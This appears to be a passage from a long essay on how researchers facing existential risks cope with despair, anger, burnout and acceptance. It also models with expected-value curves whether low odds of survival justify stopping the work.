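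McKinnon examines people who despair of making any difference to climate change by cutting their own emissions. One of their reasons is that a single person's emissions are too small to matter. McKinnon answers with an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches. Each switch seems to increase the current by too little for the victim to notice, yet with all of them on he is in agony. Kagan argues that at least one switch must make a noticeable difference, because if the victim reports no pain at the start and pain at the end, his answer must have changed at some switch. Likewise, McKinnon says, some individual emissions must have made things perceptibly worse, and any one person's could be among them.

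Their other reason is that they can't bring themselves to change. McKinnon borrows a definition from the philosopher David Estlund, who says a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. By this definition, someone who can't summon the will to live differently may still be able to. Similarly, selfishness doesn't excuse a man from sharing, and wouldn't even if everyone else were selfish too.

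These arguments show that one person could make a difference, which is all McKinnon claims. She adds that anyone who hopes to stop climate change alone ought to despair. But she uses "despair" for two judgements, that success is impossible and that it is extremely unlikely. Showing that success is possible refutes only the first. A researcher who says "it could work, but the chance is one in a billion" already accepts her conclusion.

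McKinnon cares about despair because it can be self-fulfilling. She imagines a climber at the edge of a crevasse who is committed to going on but doesn't know whether she can make the jump. The climber's odds improve if she believes she can. That is plausible for a jump, a speech or a negotiation, where nerves hurt performance. It is much less plausible for a pathogen detector, which will work or fail regardless of what its designer believes, although she may build it more patiently if she thinks it could work. Before jumping, the climber should also measure the gap and look for a way round.

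In The Irish Times (2022), McKinnon described the last people on a ravaged island, whose leaders build the biggest bonfire in history and dance around it naked. She asked whether that is worse than sharing out what remains so that some of them can live. It obviously is, so some choices are better than others even then. This is a good answer to people who have given up on climate change, where every fraction of a degree counts. It helps less against extinction, which would leave no survivors to share anything.

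Mara van der Lugt's *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) draws on the Czech dissident Václav Havel to distinguish hope for a result from the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out. As Inside Story explains, she calls these green hope and blue hope, after two versions of a painting by G. F. Watts. Her main example of blue hope, according to New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*, is the Warsaw ghetto uprising of 1943. The fighters had almost no prospect of winning, but she thinks justice, dignity and solidarity were enough to justify the revolt.

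Van der Lugt also expects optimistic activists to burn out when things go badly, because they depend on success in a way that pessimists don't. She asks people to expect nothing from their efforts except the knowledge that they did what they were called on to do. Her prediction about burnout could well be true of some people, but she defends it with philosophy and examples, not data on how long activists stay. Testing it would require asking new activists what they expect and counting who is still there after the first big defeat.

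Blue hope also doesn't help people choose between tasks. Van der Lugt thinks "we know what we have to do" about the climate, but people working on engineered pandemics often don't know, and a useless project can feel as meaningful as a useful one. Researchers can use blue hope to keep going, but they need green hope, or at least an estimate, to decide what to work on.

Some writers would do without hope altogether. Menges and Altehenger argue in *The Value of Climate Despair* that despair is a particularly apt way of recognising how bad things are. Swanigan, in *It's Time To Give Up Hope For A Better Climate*, wants people to find the selfless courage that comes when their time is nearly up. The political theorist Benjamin McKean has questioned whether political action needs hope, and in *How to Blow Up Climate Despair* (2024) he finds shortcomings both in proofs that individuals matter and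 in hope for a future we can't yet imagine. The fourth researcher wrote the comments because she thought somebody should, which is some evidence for these writers' view if she is realistic.

An older complaint is that hope makes people complacent. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (2016), the psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding gave 431 Americans different messages about carbon emissions. People who read that emissions were slowing felt less distress, saw less risk and reported less motivation to act than people who read a pessimistic message. They felt no more able to make a difference, although the good news was supposed to have that effect. The experiment measured motivation shortly after reading, so it can't show what anyone did later.

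But that message encouraged people to expect success. In *Hope and climate change* (2012), Maria Ojala surveyed 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults and distinguished two sources of hope. Those whose hope came from trusting themselves and others to act reported more environmentally friendly behaviour, even after she controlled for values and knowledge. Those whose hope came from playing the problem down tended to report less. People who already recycle may find it easier to be hopeful about recycling. Still, the pattern fits the idea that complacency comes from thinking the danger is small. If that is right, hope is unlikely to make the fourth researcher complacent.

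Some of the 30 people in *Cultivating Valiance* find hope in how much is still unknown. They might put the chance of survival below 1%, but they focus on approaches nobody has explored yet, and recall that people were lost for a long time before they learned to fly or split the atom. These examples are encouraging partly because they leave out failures such as that of the alchemists, who also had unexplored approaches for centuries but never turned lead into gold.

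### Anger and the wish to protect

*Cultivating Valiance* describes how its author began asking people about their feelings because her own puzzled her. When she learned that AI might kill everyone, she felt energised instead of despairing, and wanted to punch the problem in the face. She hoped to pass this feeling on to people who were anxious or depressed, but did not know where it came from. Someone suggested that it might be a protective instinct, since she has children. Nobody else among the 30 people she asked reported the same experience, so either it is rare or people who have it seldom end up in AI safety.

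Parenthood doesn't always have this effect. *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is by a new father who also wants to protect his daughter, but he writes mainly about his grief that he can't promise her an adolescence. He treats what to believe, what to do, what to pay attention to and what to feel as separate questions, so he could grieve and still work. But an anxious reader can't acquire the other writer's fighting spirit just by having a child.

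Research on climate change suggests that anger is linked to activism. Gregersen, Andersen and Tvinnereim surveyed about 2,000 Norwegian adults for *The strength and content of climate anger* (2023). The Guardian reported that for every two steps up the anger scale, people were about one step higher on the activism scale, and that activism's link with anger was seven times as strong as its link with hope. Fear and guilt predicted support for climate policies better than anger did, and sadness, fear and hope were better predictors of changes in people's own behaviour.

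Stanley and colleagues surveyed 5,483 people in Australia for *From anger to action* (2021). Those who felt angry about climate change reported more activism and better mental health, once the researchers controlled for how anxious and depressed they felt about it. So anger needn't be as corrosive as Seneca thought. But people answered each of the two surveys only once, so some activists may have become angry after they joined, by spending time with other angry people.

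A broader meta-analysis by van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008) combined 182 effects from research on collective action, which covered attitudes and intentions as well as behavior. A sense of injustice correlated with taking part at about 0.35, the belief that the group could succeed at 0.34, and identification with the group at 0.38. Feeling the injustice predicted more than judging that something was unfair. Each correlation accounts for only 12–14% of the variation, and anger predicts participation little better than the belief that the group can succeed, which is a reason to doubt that anger can replace hope.

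Anger also requires a target. People can be angry with AI companies and governments, and perhaps with firms that sell synthetic DNA without checking the order. A natural pandemic offers far fewer targets, and people may end up blaming whoever is nearest. Even with a target, anger may not lead to useful work. The cynic in the group is already furious with the ministry, but that anger only got the consultation email deleted.

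### Exhaustion and rash plans

All these people stay emotionally invested in a fight they expect to lose, which is tiring. Yudkowsky wrote that he had fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, and had burned himself out to some degree. He had done this deliberately and didn't regret it, but he was now trying a little less hard. Turner wanted to play to win, but he told readers who felt guilty not to force themselves to work more hours.

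*Frayed All Over* (2015) by Paul Gorski and Cher Chen shows how a group can make burnout worse. They interviewed 14 activists for social justice in education who had burned out. Some described a culture of martyrdom, in which colleagues treated self-care as self-indulgence. Because everyone interviewed had burned out, we can't infer from the interviews how common this is, but a group that prides itself on fighting to the last should probably expect the same trouble.

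Spencer Greenberg looks for a way to stay committed with less strain. In Luisa Rodriguez's summary, he recommends acceptance, meaning that you stop mentally fighting reality so that you can act. His example is a patient who will probably die, accepts the odds, and does everything she can to improve them. Ladish disliked the word "dignity" because it also brought to mind a dying patient, but Greenberg's patient is still trying every treatment.

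Desperation can also lead people to try harmful plans. A commenter on Ladish's post argued that it is much easier to think of a plan that does huge damage than of one that solves the problem. He thought most readers would interpret "play to your outs" sensibly, but that a few who didn't could outweigh the rest. If 999 readers each do one unit of good and the thousandth does 2,000 units of harm, the slogan has made things worse. Ladish replied that people drawn to destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult. Its members made many mistakes, but they still killed more than a dozen people when they released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

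There is some evidence that low hopes and hostile feelings make extreme action more attractive. In *Explaining Radical Group Behavior* (2011), Nicole Tausch and colleagues studied 332 German students opposed to tuition fees, 156 Muslims in India and 466 Muslims in Britain. Anger was mostly associated with lawful protest. People who felt contempt, or who believed their group's ordinary efforts wouldn't work, were more likely to support more extreme action or be willing to take it, perhaps because they felt they had nothing to lose. The studies relied on what people said they supported or would do, and none was about existential risk.

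If the pattern carries over, the fourth researcher's anger at the ministry is fairly safe as long as she thinks a comment might change something. She should be more careful if she comes to despise the officials and believe that nothing lawful will ever work. Yudkowsky's rule against breaking ethical commitments for a plan that will probably fail was meant for that situation. She would do well to adopt it beforehand, because people in despair can usually persuade themselves that their own plan is the exception.

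## Whether low odds of success are a reason to stop

The fourth researcher thinks humanity has a 2% chance of getting through the century. That estimate could depress anyone, and depressed people often work less. A colleague who isn't depressed might also tell her to stop, because nothing she does can be worth much when the odds are so poor. This argument is about what her work achieves, so it could be right however she feels.

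### The change in the probability

If efforts to prevent a catastrophe have a 2% chance of success, someone deciding whether to keep working on them needs to know how much lower that chance would be if she stopped. A pessimist can think the chance is low and still believe her work raises it, whereas a fatalist believes her work makes no difference.

A high chance of catastrophe doesn't by itself show that working to prevent it is worthwhile. Critics sometimes call work on AI safety a "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward that he almost certainly can't deliver. Defenders reply that the chance of an AI catastrophe is high. Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, points out that this doesn't answer the charge. Suppose God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes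 to heaven or hell, and a stranger offers to rig it for heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but you should keep your wallet because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin. Thornley does think that individuals have a reasonable chance of averting an AI catastrophe, but that claim needs a separate argument.

### An S-shaped curve

To get from odds to the value of effort, we need some assumption about how effort changes the odds. A common one is the S-shaped logistic curve. If *x* is everyone's total effort and *p* is the chance of survival, then

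*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)).

The logistic curve, which here converts total effort into a chance of survival *p*, is the inverse of the log odds in which Yudkowsky counted dignity. Zero on the effort scale is the amount that gives an even chance, and each further unit multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), so a small addition to the total effort raises the chance of survival in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*).

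| Chance of survival | *p*(1 − *p*) | Value of a little more effort, compared with 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | the same |
| 20% | 0.16 | about two thirds |
| 5% | 0.0475 | about a fifth |
| 2% | 0.0196 | about a thirteenth |
| 1% | 0.0099 | about a twenty-fifth |

Suppose one person's career adds a thousandth of a unit. If the chance of survival is 50%, she raises it by 0.025 percentage points, which saves an expected two million lives in a world of eight billion. If the chance is 1%, she saves an expected 79,000. Bad odds therefore make her work less valuable, by a factor of about 25. But its value reaches zero only if the chance of survival is exactly zero, and 79,000 lives is still far more than most people save in their careers.

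The assumption that her career adds a thousandth of a unit affects the result much more than the odds do. If it adds only a billionth, she saves an expected two lives at even odds and 0.08 at 1%. Someone trying to talk her out of the work would therefore do better to argue that her contribution is tiny than that humanity is doomed.

The curve is also symmetrical, so someone who gives humanity a 99% chance should value another year's work as little as someone who gives it 1%.

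A contributor to the discussion of *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that an estimate of doom only has to be high enough to be worth worrying about. On the logistic curve, this is roughly true when the chance of survival is between 20% and 80%, because the slope, and so the value of extra work, varies only between 0.16 and 0.25. It is false near the bottom, where someone who puts the chance of survival at 1% should value the work ten times as highly as someone who puts it at 0.1%. *Success without dignity*, a reply to Yudkowsky's pessimism, places humanity in the middle of the curve, with a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field hardly grows, and concludes that extra effort is unusually valuable now.

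A 25-fold cut can still be enough to change what someone should do. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* estimates that, among the problems people seriously consider, the share solved by doubling resources varies by a factor of about 100 to 1,000. If work on existential risk was ten times as valuable as her next best option, she should now choose the other option, but if it was 1,000 times as valuable, it is still 40 times as valuable after the cut.

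### Other curves

The factor of 25 depends on the logistic curve, and nobody has measured the real one. In *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt supposes that people solve a problem once they put in enough resources. Nobody knows in advance how much is enough, so the shape of the curve depends on what people believe about the difficulty.

If people know roughly how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it follows an S-shaped curve as total effort grows. If they don't know even the order of magnitude of the effort required, Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort as equally likely to bring success. Suppose the problem will take somewhere between 100 and a million person-years to solve. The chance of success then reaches 1% after about 110 person-years and 50% after 10,000. One more person-year adds about 0.1 percentage points at the first stage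 but only 0.001 at the second, so extra work is much more valuable at the stage when the odds are low.

| Curve linking effort to the chance of success | Value of a little more effort at 1%, compared with 50% |
|---|---|
| Equal chance for each doubling, from 100 to a million person-years | about 91 times as much |
| Straight line | the same |
| Normal (bell-shaped belief about the threshold) | about a fifteenth |
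| Logistic | about a twenty-fifth |
| Cauchy (like the bell, but with much fatter tails) | about a thousandth |

Whether low odds are a reason to stop depends on why they are low. If hardly anyone has worked on a problem, low odds may be a reason to start. If thousands of people have worked on it for decades and are still far from a solution, the same odds are more discouraging. If they know exactly how much progress success requires and can't make it in time, more effort is useless.

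The curve also affects how much newcomers add. In the discussion of *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, one commenter thought 500 researchers would have much more than half as good a chance of averting disaster as 1,000 would, so each new person adds less than the average. That is plausible if the easiest gains come first, but at the bottom of an S-shaped curve, the second 500 people add more than the first 500.

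### Impatience

Economists have found another way in which high risk might weaken the case for prevention. People usually give a benefit less weight the longer they have to wait for it, partly because they might die first. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) add the risk of human extinction and leave out every reason for impatience other than the risk of death. Each year, there is a chance *M* that humanity goes extinct and, if it doesn't, a chance *m* that a given person dies. A selfish person multiplies the value of next year's benefits by (1 − *M*)(1 − *m*), and doesn't care which of the two dangers might prevent her from enjoying them.

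Now suppose she cares about her descendants as much as herself, and that they have children at a rate *b*. The multiplier becomes

(1 − *M*)(1 − *m*)(1 + *b*).

If births exactly replace deaths, the last two terms cancel and leave 1 − *M*. Her own mortality no longer makes her impatient, because a grandchild will enjoy whatever she misses. But extinction would kill her grandchildren too, so *M* remains. Growiec and Prettner find that *M* also remains for a social planner and for people who care about average rather than total welfare. It remains even in the "selfish gene" case, where a birth only partly makes up for a death because a child inherits half of each parent's genes.

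If *M* is 0.2% a year, such a person gives a benefit 50 years away about 90% of its full weight. If she comes to believe that *M* is 2%, she gives it 36%. If a doctor instead told her that she had a year to live, the weight would stay at 90%, as long as the family went on.

The paradox is that people who accept that extinction is likely care less about the future that prevention would protect. They therefore invest less in prevention, which makes extinction more likely and gives them reason to be even more impatient. Growiec and Prettner think this may help explain why governments neglect such risks, alongside the simpler explanation that people dismiss dangers that have never materialised. They allow an exception when people believe that a particular measure would work, because people can then approve it and lower their estimate of *M* at the same time.

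That exception covers most of the important cases, since hardly anyone pays for prevention they think won't work. The paradox mainly describes people who accept the danger but don't believe in any remedy, so they were already close to fatalism.

The result also depends on strong assumptions: the risk is the same every year, people don't respond to it by having more or fewer children, and families are large enough not to die out by chance. More importantly, nobody in the model decides how much to spend on prevention. Growiec and Prettner work out how impatient people would be and infer the effect on prevention from that.

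In the simplest case, the population is constant and every year is worth the same amount *u*. The expected value of the future, including this year, is then *u*/*M*, where *M* is the annual risk. This value is a tenth as large at a 2% risk as at a 0.2% risk, but halving the risk for one year removes ten times as many percentage points at 2%. The two effects cancel, so halving this year's risk is worth half a year in both cases.

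Impatience weakens the case for measures that lower the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, and for anything that takes decades to work, but not for measures that quickly cut the risk by a given proportion. A pessimist has more reason to want DNA screening rules that take effect next spring than a new university department whose graduates will be useful in 2050.

*The Paradox of Doom* contains no data on what people do when their estimates rise, and the studies of saving and nuclear war didn't measure what anyone did to prevent a war.

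### The value of one safer century

David Thorstad reached the same cancellation earlier, using centuries instead of years. In *High risk, low reward*, he supposes that each century humanity survives is worth *v*, that the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and that nothing has value after extinction. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

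At a risk of 20% per century this is worth four centuries, and at 0.1% it is worth 999.

Suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks alone. She has raised the chance of surviving the century by *fr*. If humanity does survive, it has had one century worth *v* and faces the same prospects as before, which makes survival worth *v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, or *v*/*r*. Her gain is therefore

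*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

Halving the risk is worth the same whether the risk is high or low. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points and protects a future worth five centuries, for an expected gain of half a century. Halving a 2% risk adds only one point but protects a future worth fifty centuries, so the expected gain is also half a century.

Reducing risk is worth less when the risk is high if effort removes a fixed number of percentage points. One point is then worth 0.01*v*/*r*, where *v* is the value of a century and *r* is the risk per century, so cutting a risk from 61% to 60% is worth about a thirtieth as much as cutting one from 2% to 1%. The same is true if life keeps getting better, because high risk makes it unlikely that anyone will see the best centuries. If each century adds as much value again as the first, cutting this century's risk by a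 tenth is worth half the value of the first century when the risk is 20%, and fifty times that century's value when the risk is 0.2%.

Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, far above that of fighting poverty or disease, but he accepts that some of the work may be worth doing for the sake of people alive today. In Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), he suggests moving some existential risk funding back to causes such as global health, and warns that campaigners who insist that the risk is high are helping their opponents. This could lead a donor to choose another charity, but it isn't a reason to do nothing.

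### If the danger passes

The usual reply to Thorstad is that risk won't stay constant. Humanity may be going through a "time of perils", in which it has dangerous technology and hasn't yet learned to manage it. If people get through, they could be safe for a very long time. Thorstad models this with *N* dangerous centuries followed by a safe future worth *V*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* then gains

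*fv*[1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*] + *fr*(1 − *r*)^(*N*−1) *V*.

The first term is always less than one century. The second can be very large, but only if the dangerous period is short. With a 20% risk per century that later drops to 0.1%, a 10% cut is worth 16 centuries if the danger lasts two centuries, 0.4 if it lasts twenty and 0.1 if it lasts fifty. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. She should do all she can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does and might as well enjoy the time she has.

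With two dangerous centuries, the large term is proportional to *r*(1 − *r*), which is greatest when *r* is 50%. A researcher who puts the risk at 60% then has more reason to cut it by a tenth than one who puts it at 20%. So whether high risk counts against the work depends largely on how long the danger will last.

Thorstad doubts that the period of high existential risk will be short. Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad says they give few details. Uniting all countries, for example, would multiply the population that the biggest governments care about by at most twenty, which he considers far too little. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from engineered diseases or hostile AI. In an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, richer societies spend more on safety until the risk almost disappears,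 but Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of risks that mostly come from technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would prefer to leave the cost to others.

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that some dangers occur only once. The world faces the risk of nuclear war every year, but it may have to survive the arrival of superintelligent AI only once, and a benevolent AI might then remove the other dangers. (*High risk, low reward* sets this possibility aside as too complicated for one paper.) The reply also objects to using a single rate of risk when nobody knows the true one. At 0.1% a year, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. But if the rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the chance is about 18%, almost entirely because the lower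 rate might be right.

The writer gives a 5–10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival, and acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement when a commenter asked why not 0.5% or 50%. But even small chances matter. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01%, Thorstad's 10% cut is worth 160 centuries. Someone who gives that scenario a 5% chance should value the cut at about eight centuries, even if she gives the other 95% to the risk never falling. She may distrust a conclusion that depends so heavily on a scenario she thinks is probably false, but that is an objection to using expected value rather than to low odds.

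### When many people stop

So far this section has treated the odds of success as something one person takes as given. But the odds depend on what other people do, and those people are considering the odds too.

Suppose 100 people are working on a risk, the logistic curve applies, and each adds 0.04 units of effort. Together they give humanity an even chance of survival. If half of them decide the situation is hopeless and leave, the chance falls to 12%. If the rest also leave, it falls to 1.8%. On the lower half of the curve, each departure also makes the next person's work less valuable. The first departure lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, and the last lowers it by only 0.07.

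Fatalism can fulfil itself in this way only if effort would have mattered. The last person to leave is almost right that her own work makes no difference, but she would be wrong to infer that the group can't change anything. If all 100 came back, they would add 48 points in total, an average of nearly half a point each, which is about seven times what she could add alone.

On the upper half of the curve, such as when the chance of survival is 90%, departures instead make the work of those who stay more valuable, which gives them a reason to continue. A spiral of quitting is therefore most dangerous where people already have the least hope. It can start without the Lazy Argument, since everyone who quits can be correctly judging the value of her own work.

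The psychologist Steven Pinker fears that constant warnings of doom lead people to withdraw from the world's problems. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* quotes him on a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the world's future looked grim and so people had to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. This is weak evidence that pessimism made anyone withdraw, because the survey measured agreement with a statement rather than behavior, and the quotation doesn't include how many of the more hopeful respondents agreed. The critic replies that writers on existential risk do consider these effects, and mentions Jennifer Jacquet's term "anthropocebo effect" for pessimism that worsens the damage by leading people to accept human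 destruction as inevitable.

One remedy is for each of the 100 to ask what everyone in her position should do, since many of them are reasoning from the same numbers and will probably reach the same answer. This won't help her if the others have already left permanently.

### Another risk or another task

Low odds of success make a piece of work less valuable, but whether someone should stop depends on what they would do instead. A person who would otherwise do nothing has little to gain by stopping. Someone who could do something better should switch to it, and could have good reason to do so even if the odds were high.

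Switching to a risk with better odds is less attractive than it looks. Suppose humanity has a 5% chance of surviving AI and an independent 95% chance of surviving engineered pandemics. Its chance of surviving both is about 4.75%. If each chance rises with effort along the same logistic curve, extra effort raises the overall chance 19 times as fast when it goes to AI as when it goes to pandemics. The low odds on AI reduce the value of both kinds of work equally, because preventing a pandemic won't save people whom AI later kills. Work on AI does more because there is far more room to improve the odds there.

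She could still have good reasons to switch. She may be a much better biologist than programmer, or the pandemic may come decades earlier, in which case preventing it would give eight billion people those decades whatever happens afterwards. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) also favours work on risks that might come early, other things being equal, because he expects more people to work on the later ones in future and extra work to bring diminishing returns.

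Low odds can also be a reason to change tasks within a field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues against the view that everything depends on aligning AI, and recommends preparing for a wider range of challenges, such as the danger that a small group of people uses AI to seize power. Someone who thinks alignment has a 50% chance of success might well take this advice. If she thinks the chance is 1%, a task that helps only if alignment succeeds has 1% of the value it would have if success were certain. She should look for tasks that raise the odds, such as slowing AI development, or that help people in the meantime.

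Repeated failure can be a reason to abandon a method. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's article about unknown difficulty imagines an engineer who thinks there is a 25% chance that anyone can build a certain bridge within the budget. If she had a 70% chance of finding a workable design by now, assuming one exists, her failure to find one should lower her estimate from 25% to about 9%. She may then be right to give up on the design, but people still need to cross the river, and a ferry might work. The fourth researcher could decide today which test results by next spring would make her give up on a particular pathogen detector, and what she would work on next. If she waits until the results arrive, she may be too disappointed to judge whether the whole cause is hopeless or only the detector has failed.

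## Whether relief through acceptance reduces effort

The fourth researcher will be disappointed if her pathogen detector fails, because she still cares a great deal whether humanity survives. Some writers who are as gloomy as she is think she would be happier, and more useful to others, if she accepted what is coming. They offer her soft salvation, and most of them deny that it makes people passive.

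### The case for acceptance

In his 2018 paper "Deep Adaptation", Jem Bendell, then a professor of sustainability leadership at the University of Cumbria, told readers to expect climate change to bring down their societies fairly soon. Reviewers for an academic journal wanted major changes, so he published it through his university instead. People in his programme are now asked what they most want to keep, what they must give up to avoid making matters worse, what older ways of living they could bring back, and whom they should make peace with. He thought hoping for a rescue took time people needed for these questions.

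Michael Dowd was an American minister who supported a climate march across the United States in 2014 by speaking in parks and churches along the route. The next year he read a book on ecological overshoot (using natural resources faster than the earth can renew them) and gradually lost hope that anyone could stop civilisation collapsing. By 2019 he was calling his outlook "post-doom", meaning the calm and gratitude that people may find once they have grieved. Until his death in 2023 he worked as a kind of pastor to others who had lost hope.

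Rushkoff came to acceptance while sitting with a dying elderly relative in a hospital. He had cancelled a trip to California, where he was going to address activists on averting apocalypse, to spend several nights with her. At first he resented not being somewhere he could work on solutions, but he came to feel that keeping her company was the most substantial thing he had ever done for anyone. He decided to stop being an "agent of change" and become an "agent of care". He suggests that civilisation is dying too, and that people could give it palliative care instead of looking for the next clever intervention.

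"Here's the exit", a 2022 LessWrong essay by Valentine, compares fear of AI to an addiction. Valentine had been through a period of terror that ended in a brush with severe depression and suicide. In Valentine's view, people use arguments about the end of the world to stay too alarmed to notice an older pain that they can't bear to feel. Valentine says that if your heart is pounding but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you aren't perceiving your situation accurately. Valentine's remedy is to feel the fear in the body, a few seconds at a time, until the urge to escape into strategy fades. Valentine doesn't claim that AI is safe, and wants people to come back and help once they are "sober".

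These writers are right that many frightened people have no useful work to neglect. Rushkoff thinks most of us just watch the horror on a screen. Someone who accepts collapse and starts checking on her neighbours does more than she did when she read about melting ice every evening. One reader of Valentine's essay said that brooding on AI strategy had been a form of escapism, and that learning to stop was a key step towards making progress on the problem. Expecting collapse also doesn't always stop people from protesting. Bendell's paper had many readers in Extinction Rebellion, whose members were blocking roads and bridges to demand faster cuts in emissions.

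### Caring for people and preventing the catastrophe

Rushkoff wants people to meet their neighbours, tend their gardens, love their children and check on the elderly after extreme weather. Dowd wrote in 2023 that post-doom actions tend to be small and local, and free of "frantic imperatives to engage in protests" aimed at transforming the system. He also passed on Karen Perry's list of the benefits of accepting collapse, which includes urgency and empathy, but also release from pressure and guilt, and time to have fun with the bucket list.

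These are good things to do, and checking on a neighbour during a heatwave can save a life, but they mostly help people live through a collapse. That help is very valuable with climate change and somewhat valuable in a pandemic, since people find it easier to stay at home if a neighbour brings food. Work on extinction risks, however, is valuable only to the extent that it helps prevent extinction.

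Dowd, for example, went from supporting a march meant to cut emissions to consoling people who no longer thought that cuts would save them. He may well have been better at consoling people, but a measure of only how hard he worked would not show that he had left prevention.

Rushkoff argues that care could also prevent some disasters. If most people took it up, they would buy and compete less, which would put less strain on the planet. He recalls a nurse telling his father that accepting hospice care didn't mean he had to die. He says the general plan "couldn't hurt," but it could if it appealed to people who would otherwise have been getting companies to screen DNA orders. He is grateful to those who are still trying to change political systems, but he also thinks that people use strategy to avoid grief, and that view does little to encourage others to join them.

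The comparison with a hospice assumes that the patient is dying and that treatment has stopped helping. If a patient had a 60% chance of dying and a treatment could lower it, her doctors would normally offer the treatment, and she could receive comfort care too. In 2010 Jennifer Temel and colleagues reported a trial of 151 people with advanced lung cancer. Those who received early palliative care alongside the usual cancer treatment had a better quality of life than those who received only the usual treatment, and their median survival was about two and a half months longer. Relief did not replace treatment in this trial because the doctors continued to provide both.

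Thomas Nicholas, Galen Hall and Colleen Schmidt disputed Bendell's prognosis in 2020. They argued that climate science doesn't show that collapse is inevitable, and that telling people it is could weaken efforts to limit warming.

Part of the dispute comes from using "acceptance" for three different things. A person can accept her feelings, letting fear or grief be there without fighting it or letting it control her actions. She can accept uncertainty, and work without first knowing whether humanity will survive. Or she can accept the outcome, and stop trying to change it. Valentine mainly recommends accepting feelings, and someone who accepts only her fear still has every reason to prevent what she is afraid of. Rushkoff and Dowd go further and ask people to accept collapse itself.

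### How relief might weaken effort

The case against soft salvation starts from the idea that distress motivates effort. The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier compared pursuing a goal to a thermostat, which acts on the gap between the actual and the desired temperature. In their theory, people feel bad when they are closing the gap too slowly, which pushes them to try harder. When they are ahead of schedule, they feel good and ease off.

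A researcher who is frightened of a pandemic could therefore get relief by making progress, by giving up the goal, or by calming herself directly. If she calms herself, she also loses some of her motivation to do anything about the danger.

Fear can push people only so far, however. *You have to let go sometimes* (Kappes and Schattke, 2022), a review of research on abandoning goals, describes a theory in which effort rises with the difficulty of a task while success seems possible and worth the trouble, then drops sharply once it doesn't. Someone so frightened that she thinks the task is impossible may already be past the drop, in which case calming her down won't reduce her effort much. The review also describes the psychologist Eric Klinger's account of letting go, in which people first try harder, then get angry, then become sad and resigned, and finally recover by committing themselves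 to something new. The resigned researcher's history of quarantine looks much like that last stage.

Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues made the best-known case that letting go is healthy. According to *Self-Regulatory Responses to Unattainable Goals*, they proposed that giving up an unattainable goal prevents repeated failure and frees energy for other goals. In 2003 they published the Goal Adjustment Scale, a questionnaire that measures how easily people stop pursuing a goal they can't reach and how readily they find another.

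*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of goal adjustment. People who gave up goals more readily had less stress (a correlation of −0.25), less anxiety (−0.21) and less depression (−0.14), but they also made less progress towards their goals (−0.13). The link with progress hardly changed when the researchers kept only experiments and studies that followed people over time.

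This is the pattern one would expect if relief reduced effort, but the effect looks small. A correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation in progress. Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence overall as low to moderate in quality, because most studies questioned people only once, results varied widely, and journals may have left disappointing ones unpublished. The link with progress is also somewhat circular, because the questionnaire partly measures how easily people say they reduce their effort, so one would expect high scorers to make less progress.

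The benefits are also less certain than Wrosch's theory suggests. Riddell and colleagues found no reliable link between giving up goals and positive wellbeing, such as satisfaction with life, but they did find a link with more physical and social problems. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* found that people who gave up goals more readily had less positive feeling, lower self-esteem and less belief in their own abilities, perhaps because people who doubt their abilities give up sooner. Taking up new goals had a clearer association with wellbeing (0.26 in the meta-analysis), so giving up a goal without taking up another may not bring much relief.

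Riddell and colleagues would also count it as re-engagement if someone gave up on a failing detector and started campaigning for DNA screening. Soft salvation is more of a problem when the new goal is unrelated to the danger.

This research is mostly about the wellbeing of the person who lets go, but giving up on work against existential risk also affects other people. A footballer who gives up hope of turning professional bears most of the loss herself and gets most of the relief, whereas a researcher who gives up on preventing a pandemic gets the relief while other people bear nearly all of the risk. Letting go could be good for the researcher and still be a bad decision overall.

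Letting go also seems to require some certainty. *Regoaling*, a paper about parents of seriously ill children changing what they want from medical care, lists certainty that the original goal is unattainable as one of the things that help people let go. Someone who thinks humanity has a 40% chance of surviving doesn't have that certainty, and if she wants the relief badly enough, she may be tempted to lower her estimate to zero.

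### Stopping work while still caring

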